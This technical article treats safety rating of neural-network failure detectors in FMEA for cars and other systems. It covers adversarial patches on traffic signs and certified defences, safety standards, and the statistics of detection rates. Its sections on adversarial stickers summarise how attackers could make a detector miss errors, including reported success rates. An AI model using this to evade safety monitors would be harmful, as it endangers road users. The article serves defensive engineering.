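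PatchCleanser, a defence against deceptive stickers, covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting labels. At least one cover hides the whole sticker, as long as the sticker is no larger than the defence assumes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet, PatchCleanser was 83.9% accurate on unaltered images and could guarantee the correct label for 62.1% of images when a square sticker covered 2% of the pixels.

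Traffic signs were harder at first, because normally trained networks misclassified partly covered signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images with two such networks. Training them on partly covered signs raised this to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. At least 40% of the images still had no guarantee, and the experiment used digital patches instead of printed ones.

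A system that can slow down or hand over control may need only a warning, not the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Chan, 2025) describes a method that is certain to flag every harmful patched version of a certified image. Unlike earlier methods, it can also certify some images that the network misclassifies without a patch. A team still has to measure what share of its own images can be certified.

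### How much of a threat are such attacks?

Many successful attacks assume access that a real attacker may not have. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. They designed the altered signs using publicly available networks, because the carmakers keep theirs secret. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

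One likely reason is that the cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, such an attack succeeds 65% of the time.

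These results weaken the case for treating every laboratory attack as a road hazard, but the threat remains. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistent success against a commercial system in real driving. Cost and access are weak deterrents, because printed stickers are cheap and anyone can reach a roadside sign. The need for physical access is a stronger deterrent when the camera is inside a locked factory. Neither study measured how often people attempt such attacks.

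### Separate rows for accidents and attacks

A detected fraction measured on accidental failures averages over the errors that happen to occur, but an attacker can choose errors that the detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 950 of 1,000 accidental errors. If an attacker can reliably reproduce one of the other 50, the detected fraction for that attack is zero.

Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines already distinguish safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which somebody deliberately exploits a weakness. An FMEA team can do the same by giving the two causes separate rows:

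| | Low sun hides a pedestrian | Somebody alters an object to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the frequency rating | Weather and driving records | Judgement about motive, access and cost |
| Evidence for the monitoring rating | Detected fraction on labelled drives in glare | Adaptive tests or a certificate |
| When to review the ratings | The network, camera or region changes | The same changes, or a stronger attack appears |

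The frequency rating accounts for how rare attacks are. Rarity doesn't improve the monitoring rating (M), because it doesn't make the detector harder for an informed attacker to evade. Without adaptive tests or a certificate, the team should leave M at 10 in the second row. Adaptive tests before release can improve the detection rating (D) under the same conditions as any other test.

Some teams may prefer to put deliberate causes in a separate security analysis, since nobody can measure the frequency of an attack that hasn't happened yet. The FMEA should then refer to that analysis and state that its detection and monitoring ratings cover only accidental causes.

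## What safety standards accept

A manufacturer that has tested its monitor, even against attackers, must still convince an assessor that the evidence is sufficient. None of the main safety documents gives a detection percentage that a manufacturer can claim just for adding a monitor to a neural network. The documents differ in whether they mention such monitors and in what evidence they call for.

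| Document | Subject | Monitoring of a learned component | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics | Not specifically | Coverage for hardware, prescribed methods for software |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Vehicles that can be unsafe without a fault | One possible countermeasure | Tests against a risk criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Yes | A safety argument for each project |
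| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and safety functions in any industry | Yes | Independence, performance tests and statistics |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Autonomous products | Yes | A safety case and data from use |
| EASA concept paper (2024) | Machine learning in aviation | Yes | Checks on inputs and outputs, with a backup if needed |
| DIN SPEC 92005 (2024) | Uncertainty estimates | Through the estimates | Tests of the estimates |

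### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 sets failure-rate limits and coverage metrics for hardware, but for software it prescribes methods such as coding guidelines and fault injection, without a target failure rate (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*). The standard applies to the chip and the program that run a network, but it doesn't address failures caused by inadequate training data.

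The missed pedestrian falls under ISO 21448 because no part of the car malfunctioned. This standard covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a function that works as designed, and the triggering conditions that expose them. In the camera row, the insufficiency is the network's poor performance in glare, and the triggering condition is low sun. The manufacturer has to set an acceptable level of risk and show that the remaining risk is below it. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) argues that this process should lead to a mandatory monitor for camera images unlike the training data, although the standard has no clause requiring one.

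ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can rate the same network differently. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception system mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, so the car offers hands-free driving there. Under ISO 26262, the paper rates this hazard "QM" (quality management), below the lowest of the standard's four safety levels. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs a further risk assessment because it could cause severe injuries and drivers can't always control it. A manufacturer that stopped at the QM rating would have no safety requirement for the network and little reason to monitor it.

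### A separate argument for each project

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional parts around them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) helps each manufacturer build its own safety case, which it calls an assurance argument. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The specification also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned failure detector needs its own requirements and evidence. ISO sells the full text, but the introduction and table of contents are available in a free preview.

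The specification covers monitoring in several places. One clause covers safety analysis, including analysis based on test results, and another covers technical safety measures during operation. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex on architectural measures has headings for redundancy, out-of-distribution data, uncertainty quantification and monitoring of the environment. A manufacturer can so cite the specification as a reason to consider most of the monitors described so far, but not as evidence that any of them works.

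*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late, because it assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, engineers have no such rates for Level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask the driver to take over. Without an allowed error rate, nobody can decide whether a monitor catches enough of the network's errors.

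ISO also marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a planned series of full standards. Part 1 will define terms. ISO plans to set general requirements in Part 2 and more detailed ones, such as those for machine learning, in later parts. A manufacturer should therefore state which edition its argument follows.

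### A worked example with stop signs

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published an example of such an argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The process runs from the vehicle to the network:

1. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles.
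2. They convert this into requirements for the network. For example, it must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.
3. They combine these requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.
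4. They collect and check the training data, then train and select a network.
5. People who did not develop the network create a separate dataset to verify it.

The example includes only one runtime check on the network, and it is optional. Before an image reaches the network, the software can reject it for low light, high noise or a damaged camera, and the car can then switch to a safe state. In the argument, this check lets engineers make assumptions about the images the network receives. It doesn't detect wrong outputs, and Hawkins gives no detected fraction for it. Almost all the evidence comes from the requirements, the data and the tests before release.

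The 95% requirement does not limit how the misses are distributed. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs, each in view for 60 frames. A network that detects 19 of them in every frame and never detects the other one is right in 95% of the frames, so it meets the requirement, but the car may drive through a junction without stopping. The car combines several frames before it acts, but that helps only if the network detects the sign in some of them. The team would also have to count the signs that the network misses in every frame.

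A monitor could matter more if the tests reveal a limit. In the example, the network met its precision target until the artificial haze reached a strength of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that a manufacturer might respond by restricting the system to fog below a certain density. The safety argument would then depend on the car's ability to recognise denser fog. The relevant evidence would be the share of drives in fog above that limit that the monitor flags in time, measured in real fog as well as in altered images.

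### Where the network sits in the system

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report for all industries, so it offers guidance instead of binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. The first step in TR 5469's example scheme is to identify the learned component's role. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

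| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | Network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Belongs to that system but makes no such decisions | Learned failure detector used for diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | Network that labels test images |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it | Network that controls a machine with a separate emergency stop |
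| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Network isolated from the safety system |

The scheme then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep networks probably belong in Class II or III. The scheme accepts a Class III network only at level D, so if a safety function still depends on such a network, the manufacturer can't make it acceptable by adding a failure detector.

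The report discusses runtime monitors in detail and warns that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". It distinguishes monitors of the input from monitors of the output. Simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, while an output monitor can also catch errors on familiar inputs. If the monitor itself uses AI, its developers have to consider how independent it is from the network. They should also establish:

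- which faults the monitor detects
- how those faults become visible during use
- how well the monitor performs in comparison with others
- what the system does after a detection

These are sensible questions for an FMEA team, although the report sets no minimum performance. For redundant networks, it suggests an argument that they have no common-cause failures, supported by tests and simulation. Such an argument is hard to make because the experiments on redundancy described earlier found strongly correlated errors, and a simulation can't reveal a shared error in a situation nobody simulated.

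The report does allow statistical evidence. Engineers can calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error rate if the test data resemble the data in use. The report also recommends adding more examples of rare but dangerous events, so that their share of the data reflects their risk instead of their frequency. The added examples provide more evidence about causes such as low sun but change the mix of causes, which is another reason to report the detected fraction separately for each cause.

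ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that sets requirements, is due to replace the report. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. The committee comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

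### Autonomous products, aircraft and uncertainty estimates

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves the choice of technology and the performance targets to the manufacturer. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. For example, a manufacturer that claims its monitor catches 90% of missed pedestrians could label a sample of drives each month and check the figure. These indicators make UL 4600 useful for a monitor whose performance may change after release.

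The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about what to monitor. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA expects applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the intended operating conditions and outputs within specified performance limits, and to tell the user about any deviation. If the evidence about the network's training and behaviour still leaves too much risk, applicants should add further protection, such as a monitor that switches the AI off and hands over to a traditional backup system. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI, so the guidance is likely to change.

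DIN SPEC 92005 gives guidelines and requirements for developing and using uncertainty estimates in machine learning. A small group can produce a DIN SPEC quickly, without the full consensus process behind a German standard. Following DIN SPEC 92005 can show that a manufacturer chose and tested its uncertainty estimate methodically. But a well-tested estimate can still miss confident errors, so the manufacturer also needs the fraction of errors detected at its operating threshold.

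### Treating the monitor as a conventional safety mechanism

Manufacturers can use these documents to support three different claims about a monitor. The most ambitious is that the monitor counts as an ordinary ISO 26262 safety mechanism and can be given a diagnostic coverage. Yang and Wang make this claim for their driving-simulator monitor. The standard calls for independent mechanisms with sufficient coverage, and they argue that their monitor qualifies because engineers can verify its rules. Engineers can also trace each safety goal to a written rule, and each rule to the monitor's decisions and logs.

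This approach is practical because assessors already know how to examine conventional software, and a coverage figure makes suppliers' products easier to compare. A manufacturer could claim, for instance, that under the conditions it tested, the monitor catches a stated share of cases in which a detected pedestrian disappears within 30 metres.

It could not extend that figure to all of the network's errors. The coverage levels in ISO 26262-5 apply to typical hardware failures, so the manufacturer has to justify its own number. Making the monitor independent of the network is also difficult. Yang and Wang's rules are separate from the network, but they use its labels and confidence scores. When the network labeled a pedestrian as a statue with high confidence, the monitor had no other information to correct the error.

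### Treating the monitor as part of an argument

Under ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, a manufacturer can make a more cautious claim, in which the monitor is one of several reasons to consider the risk acceptable and doesn't need its own coverage figure. The main reason to do this is that a network's errors depend on where and when people use it, so a single coverage percentage can be misleading. The manufacturer can instead combine tests of the network, limits on its use, monitors and data from the road.

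Abbaspour and colleagues show how such an argument can still use numbers. In their hands-off example, the perception system calculates, at least five times a second, its confidence that the car is on a suitable road. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. Engineers then use tests to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for example by raising the threshold to 0.85.

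The final comparison is valuable because it covers the network, the monitor and the car's response together. But the thresholds are only examples, and a higher one wouldn't help if the system misidentified the road with a confidence of 0.95. Engineers who adjust the threshold until the tests succeed also need new test data, because results on the old data will overstate how well the system works. Even with no undesired events, they would have to drive the car about 3 million kilometres to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

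The individual requirements also need a clear unit for counting errors. One requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five scores a second, ten hours produce 180,000 scores, so the 99% requirement would allow up to 1,800 errors, while the ten-hour limit would allow one. An assessor would have to ask whether a long run of wrong scores counts as one error or many.

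Under this approach, the manufacturer can claim that the whole system's risk is acceptable in stated conditions and explain how the monitor contributes. However, a long argument can make a weak monitor hard to notice. An assessor can check by asking whether the conclusion would hold without the monitor. If it wouldn't, the manufacturer needs to measure how many errors the monitor catches, even though no standard prescribes a figure.

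### Giving the safety requirement to a conventional monitor

The third option is to assume that the network can produce any output and have a conventional, independent monitor keep the system safe. TR 5469 calls one version a safety cage. Suppose a network controls an electric motor and a simple program limits the motor's torque. Engineers can develop the limiter under existing standards, and the network's errors cannot push the torque above the limit. The manufacturer can then base its safety claim on the limiter's reliability and needs much less evidence about the network.

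If the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and loses the benefit of the network. Fixed limits on the output can also fail when a system takes time to respond. For example, a car that is allowed to approach a wall at any speed until it is one metre away may then be going too fast to stop. TR 5469 therefore describes control methods that calculate which states the system can still recover from, and intervene before it leaves them.

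The network's reliability still affects the risk because it determines how often the monitor has to intervene. Like a failure detector, a monitor that stops a fixed share of dangerous commands lets more through when the network issues more. The manufacturer therefore has to limit the rate of dangerous commands or show that the monitor can handle them all.

A conventional monitor for the camera network is difficult to build because it has to determine whether a pedestrian is there. A program can limit speed or steering without recognising anything in the image, but a car within those limits can still hit someone. A separate radar with conventional software could meet the safety requirement only if it detects pedestrians reliably enough on its own. If it needed the camera to confirm each pedestrian before braking, meeting the requirement would again depend on the network.

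## From a measured detection rate to a rating

However a manufacturer argues its case to an assessor, the FMEA team still has to enter a whole number from 1 to 10 in the worksheet. For a detector that runs in the customer's car, that number is the monitoring rating (M). A team can derive it from test results in seven steps:

1. Define the failure mode, the hazard and what counts as one failure. For the camera network, one failure could be one pedestrian within 30 metres whom the network misses for so long that the car would hit the person.
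2. Decide how many false alarms the product can tolerate, and set the operating threshold to match.
3. Collect failures in each operating condition and count the share that the detector flags at that threshold. Pedestrians who never got a score count as undetected.
4. Weight each condition's detected fraction by that condition's share of all failures.
5. Multiply by the share of flags to which the car responds within the fault-tolerant time interval. The result is the handled share.
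6. Replace the handled share with a lower confidence bound.
7. Look up the bound on a rating scale.

The team should agree on the threshold and the scale before it sees how many failures the detector flags. Otherwise it can adjust either one until the rating looks good.

A similar count can support the detection rating (D), which covers tests before release. If a team has 20 older networks with known weaknesses and its test drives expose the weaknesses in 18 of them, it has some evidence that the method is proven. The fifth step does not apply, because no car has to respond.

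### From tolerable false alarms to a threshold

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what the car does after a flag. If every flagged frame triggers hard braking, a manufacturer might accept one false alarm in 100 hours. At 30 frames a second, that is one in 10.8 million frames. If the car only eases off the accelerator, the manufacturer might accept one an hour, or one in 108,000 frames. The gentler response allows a lower threshold, which flags more failures, but the car may then not slow down enough to avoid the pedestrian. The team must therefore choose the response and the threshold together.

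To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours of driving, the team needs about 300 hours without a false alarm. These hours can't come from the drives it used to choose the threshold.

### A worked rating

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Share of failures | Detected fraction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 70% | 85% | 59.5% |
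| Fog or glare | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 72.5% |

If the car responds in time to 90% of the flags, the handled share is 65%. If the manufacturer sells the same car in a foggier country, where the failures divide 40/40/20 instead of 70/20/10, the detector flags 60% of them and the handled share falls to 54%, although neither the network nor the detector has changed.

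A company might use 60%, the lowest coverage level in ISO 26262, as the boundary between an M of 8 and an M of 7. The car would then get a 7 in the first country and an 8 in the second. If fog and glare always cause twice as many failures as unfamiliar objects, the handled share drops below 60% once clear weather accounts for less than 56% of failures. The worksheet should therefore state the mix of failures used to calculate the rating.

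The weights have to be shares of failures, which can differ greatly from shares of driving. Suppose the car meets 70,000 pedestrians in clear weather and misses 70, meets 4,000 in fog or glare and misses 20, and meets 1,000 with unfamiliar objects, such as costumes, and misses 10. The failures divide 70/20/10, but 93% of the encounters are in clear weather. A team that weighted by encounters would calculate a detected fraction of 82% instead of 72.5%.

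Late flags can also be concentrated in some conditions. Suppose the car responds in time to 98% of flags in clear weather, 60% in fog or glare and 40% for unfamiliar objects. In the first country, the average is still about 90%, and 66% of failures are handled. In the foggier country, 48% are handled, not the 54% you would get by multiplying the detection rate by 90%. It is safer to count the failures that the detector flagged and the car responded to in time than to multiply two separate rates.

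The weights also need updating whenever developers retrain the network. If they halve the errors in clear weather and change nothing else, the handled share falls from 65% to 59%, and M gets worse. But for every 100 failures the old network produced, unhandled failures fall from 35 to 27. That improvement should be recorded in the frequency rating (F).

If the worksheet has a separate row for each condition, the team doesn't need the weights. It can rate each row on that condition's handled share (76.5%, 45% and 27% in the original example).

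### Why the AUROC can't replace the count

A supplier may report an AUROC instead of these counts, but detectors with the same AUROC can flag very different shares of failures at the threshold required in a car. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.90, with scores for correct and wrong outputs each following a bell curve. The two curves are equally wide in detector A, while in detector B the curve for wrong outputs is twice as wide as the curve for correct ones.

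| False-alarm rate | Detector A flags | Detector B flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 61% |
| 1 in 108,000 | 0.7% | 24% |

Detector A would be almost useless in a car that tolerates one false alarm an hour. The AUROC also contains no information about late flags, the mix of conditions or the number of failures in the test.

### How many failures are enough

If a detector's true detected fraction is $p$, it has a chance of $p^n$ of flagging all of $n$ independent failures. A team that sees no misses can claim a detected fraction of at least $p$ with 95% confidence if

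$$p^n \leq 0.05$$

For 90%, that takes 29 failures, because $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047. A single miss raises the number considerably.

| Detected fraction to show | Failures needed with no miss | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The sample has to contain 299 failures of the network, so if the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the team has to label about 299,000 encounters to find them. It can find them faster by testing in bad weather or a simulator, but it then has to reweight the results to match the mix of conditions on real roads.

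Yang and Wang's monitor flagged 29 of 31 failures, about 94%, but the lower 95% confidence bound on its detection rate is only about 81%. A team whose scale has a boundary at 90% should use the lower figure and give the worse rating.

For several conditions, an approximate bound combines the uncertainty of each. If $w_i$ is a condition's share of failures, $a_i$ its handled share and $n_i$ the number of failures in the test, then

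$$L = \sum_i w_i a_i - 1.645\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2\, a_i(1-a_i)}{n_i}}$$

Suppose the team tested 200 failures in each condition, and the car handled 153 in clear weather, 90 in fog or glare and 54 with unfamiliar objects. The handled share is 65.3% and the bound is 61.6%, so M stays at 7. With the same percentages but only 50 failures per condition, the bound would be 57.9% and M would be 8. The formula treats the mix as known exactly, so the true uncertainty is larger.

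### Why video frames don't count separately

A team could seem to have enough evidence by counting frames. Suppose glare hides 25 pedestrians for 12 frames each, and the detector flags all 300 frames. That looks like enough to show 99%. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that flags one will probably flag the next. If the correlation between frames of one episode is 0.9, the 300 frames are worth only

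$$\frac{300}{1 + (12-1) \times 0.9} \approx 28$$

independent failures. Counting each pedestrian once gives 25 failures, which supports a detected fraction of 89%.

Even separate pedestrians may not be independent. If the team found all 25 on one street on one evening, they shared the same sun and the same camera. A better method is to treat each drive as a unit:

1. Draw drives at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
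2. Calculate the handled share for this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the value that 95% of the results exceed.

If most failures come from two or three drives, the results will vary widely and the bound will be low. With very few drives, even this bound is unreliable, so the team needs more drives rather than more frames.

### Combining overlapping controls

Most cars have several detection controls. Two controls may flag the same failures, so a team can't add up their detected fractions. It has to run all the controls on the same set of failures and count each failure once. Suppose the team adds a radar check to the detector in the worked example. The table shows how many of the 200 failures in each condition the car handles in time.

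| Condition | With the detector | With the radar check | With either alone | With at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 153 | 120 | 110 | 163 |
| Fog or glare | 90 | 110 | 60 | 140 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 54 | 80 | 34 | 100 |

The fourth column counts failures that both controls catch, so the last column is the sum of the first two counts minus that overlap. With the 70/20/10 mix, the handled share rises from 65% to 76%. A team that assumed the controls were independent and multiplied their miss rates would calculate 84%.

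The radar check's own handled share is 57%, but the check adds only 11 percentage points to the combined share. A team deciding whether the radar check is worth having should use the 11 points. It also has to check the false alarms from both controls together. If these exceed the limit, the team must raise at least one threshold and repeat the count.

When physicians check a network's output, the team needs their miss rate on the network's own errors, which can be higher than their overall miss rate. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, in which a wrong prescription needs both a wrong network output and physicians who don't notice it. The paper would therefore lower D for the network in a second round of the analysis. Suppose a network misses 5% of lesions, and physicians miss 10% of all lesions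 but 30% of those the network misses. Then 1.5% of lesions get past both the network and the physicians, three times the 0.5% that the overall rates suggest.

### Published scales

The medical paper is unusual in using a scale with probabilities. Its D rating runs from 1, for a chance of less than 0.0001 that a failure goes undetected, to 10, for a chance of more than 0.2. The scale comes from a 2016 report on radiation therapy by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, so it wasn't designed for neural networks.

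In the paper's example, a network that isn't robust gets an occurrence of 3, a severity of 8 and a D of 10, for a risk priority number (RPN) of 240. A hardware failure gets only 5. The ratings are illustrative, and the paper warns against using them as a reference for a real analysis.

On this scale, a detector has to catch at least 80% of failures to get anything better than a 10, so adding one that catches 75% leaves D at 10. To justify a 1, a detector would have to catch about 30,000 independent failures without a miss.

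The car industry's monitoring scale relies more on wording. VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a presentation of the draft handbook, doesn't attach percentages to phrases such as "low probability", so the 60% boundary in the worked example is a convention the company has to defend.

On the in-service scale from Accendo Reliability, a weak continuous monitor can get a 3, which is better than the 4 for a planned periodic check that will "most likely" detect the failure. The three scales give the detector in the worked example, with its lower bound of 62%, very different ratings:

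| Scale | Main basis | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* | Chance that a failure goes undetected | 10 |
| VDA QMC, with a boundary at 60% | Detection and response in time | 7 |
| Accendo Reliability | Type of check | 3 or better |

A detection rating is meaningless without its scale, so a team should check which scale a supplier used before copying a rating from the supplier's worksheet.

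A newer method for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, has no detection rating. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) multiplies severity, probability and exposure to decide which failures need attention first, and sends the most severe ones to a person. This makes sense for sorting failures that monitors have already found, but it leaves out silent failures that no monitor flags, so a team still needs a separate estimate of how many failures the monitors miss.

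Teams have some freedom to define their own boundaries. However, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), standard J1739 from the US-based engineering society SAE International, requires a documented rationale and the customer's agreement for any deviation. SAE last revised the standard in January 2021 and gave it "stabilized" status in May 2026, so a scale for neural networks seems unlikely to appear there soon.

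### What the rating changes in the action priority

For the camera network, the difference between a handled share of 65% and one of 54% changes nothing in the action priority. These are the draft's conditions for a failure with severity 10:

| Frequency rating (F) | M that avoids a high priority |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | None |
| 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 |

With F at 3, an M of 7 and an M of 8 both give a high priority. Under the old system of multiplying the ratings, the risk priority number would have risen from 210 to 240.

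An M of 3 requires automatic detection and response with "a high probability". If the company defines that as 99%, a better detector alone can't reach it, because the car responds in time to only 90% of flags. Even if the detector flagged every failure, the handled share would be 90%.

When the priority is high, the team must improve the controls or document why they are adequate. The percentages help with both, because they show what each improvement would add to the original 65%:

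| Improvement | Gain in handled share |
|---|---|
| Flag 80% instead of 50% of failures in fog or glare | 5.4 points |
| Flag 95% instead of 85% of failures in clear weather | 6.3 points |
| Respond in time to 99% instead of 90% of flags | 6.5 points |

All three together would raise the handled share to 85%, which still gives an M of 7 if the next boundary is at 90%. Reducing the network's errors may be more effective. Halving them in every condition would cut unhandled failures as much as raising the handled share from 65% to 83%.

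The handbook's seven-step method also includes confirming that an action was effective, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). For a failure detector, that means repeating the count on new failures rather than those engineers used to adjust the detector.

### Is it valid to multiply ratings?

Critics object that FMEA ratings are ordinal. A D of 8 is worse than a D of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ratings has no clear meaning. The medical paper itself questions whether the multiplication is meaningful.

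Its occurrence scale runs from a failure frequency below 0.01% to one above 5%. Two equally severe failures at the limits of its scales can have the same risk priority number but occur undetected at different rates. For example, one failure might occur in 0.01% of cases and go undetected 20% of the time, while another occurs in 5% of cases and goes undetected 0.01% of the time. With occurrence and detection ratings of 1 and 10 for the first and 10 and 1 for the second, their risk priority numbers are equal, but the first occurs undetected in 20 of every million cases and the second in 5.

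The action priority table doesn't multiply the ratings, and its results can differ sharply from those of the risk priority number. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the two methods, using a risk priority number of 100 as the cutoff for action. Of the 3,199 combinations with a high action priority, 249 were below the cutoff, so a team using it would not have acted on them. Another 625 combinations had a low action priority but were at or above the cutoff.

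A lookup table still depends on judgements about where to set the thresholds, and a small change near a threshold can change the rating. In the worked example, M would change if the bound fell from 61% to 59%, but not if it fell from 89% to 61%.

The procedure above is less vulnerable to the objection because it multiplies shares of failures, which can be meaningfully multiplied (half of 80% is 40%), and converts only the final result into a rating. A team can keep the percentage beside the rating. To compare two designs, the team should multiply each network's failure rate by the share of failures that the car doesn't handle, without using the ratings.

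### When team members disagree

FMEA ratings also depend on who assigns them. Al dalain, Beithou and colleagues (2024) call the uncertainty in assigning these numbers inherent and propose a modified method to deal with it. According to the medical paper, subjective ratings can vary widely even in a real analysis.

Averaging differing ratings can produce a result that nobody on the team supports. Suppose one engineer gives test drives into low sun a D of 4 because they are a proven method, and another gives them an 8 because nobody has tried them on a neural network. With severity 10 and occurrence 3, the first rating gives a low action priority, the second a high one, and the average of 6 a medium one. The engineers disagree about a fact, and they could settle it by running the test on a network with a known weakness.

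*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that machine learning can assign severity, occurrence and detection ratings with less subjectivity, but that the results depend on the quality and amount of labelled data. This is a serious limit for silent failures, because past records are likely to leave out the ones nobody noticed. A program trained on those records could consistently give ratings that are too favourable.

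Even with a measured detection rate, engineers can disagree about what counts as a failure, which mix of conditions to use and how much time the car has to respond. But they can write these choices down, and a reviewer can recalculate the rating with different ones.

### Can a better rating hide a severe hazard?

A good detection rating could draw attention away from a failure that kills people. The action priority table reduces this danger by giving severity the most weight. The draft handbook also recommends that managers review every failure with severity 9 or 10 and a high or medium action priority. It stresses that the priority ranks the need for action, not the size of the risk.

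But the recommended review doesn't cover low priorities. With severity 10 and occurrence 3, a D of 4 gives the camera row a low priority, so an optimistic claim about the test drives could remove a deadly failure from the managers' list. A company can prevent this by sending managers every row with severity 9 or 10 and the evidence for its detection and monitoring ratings.
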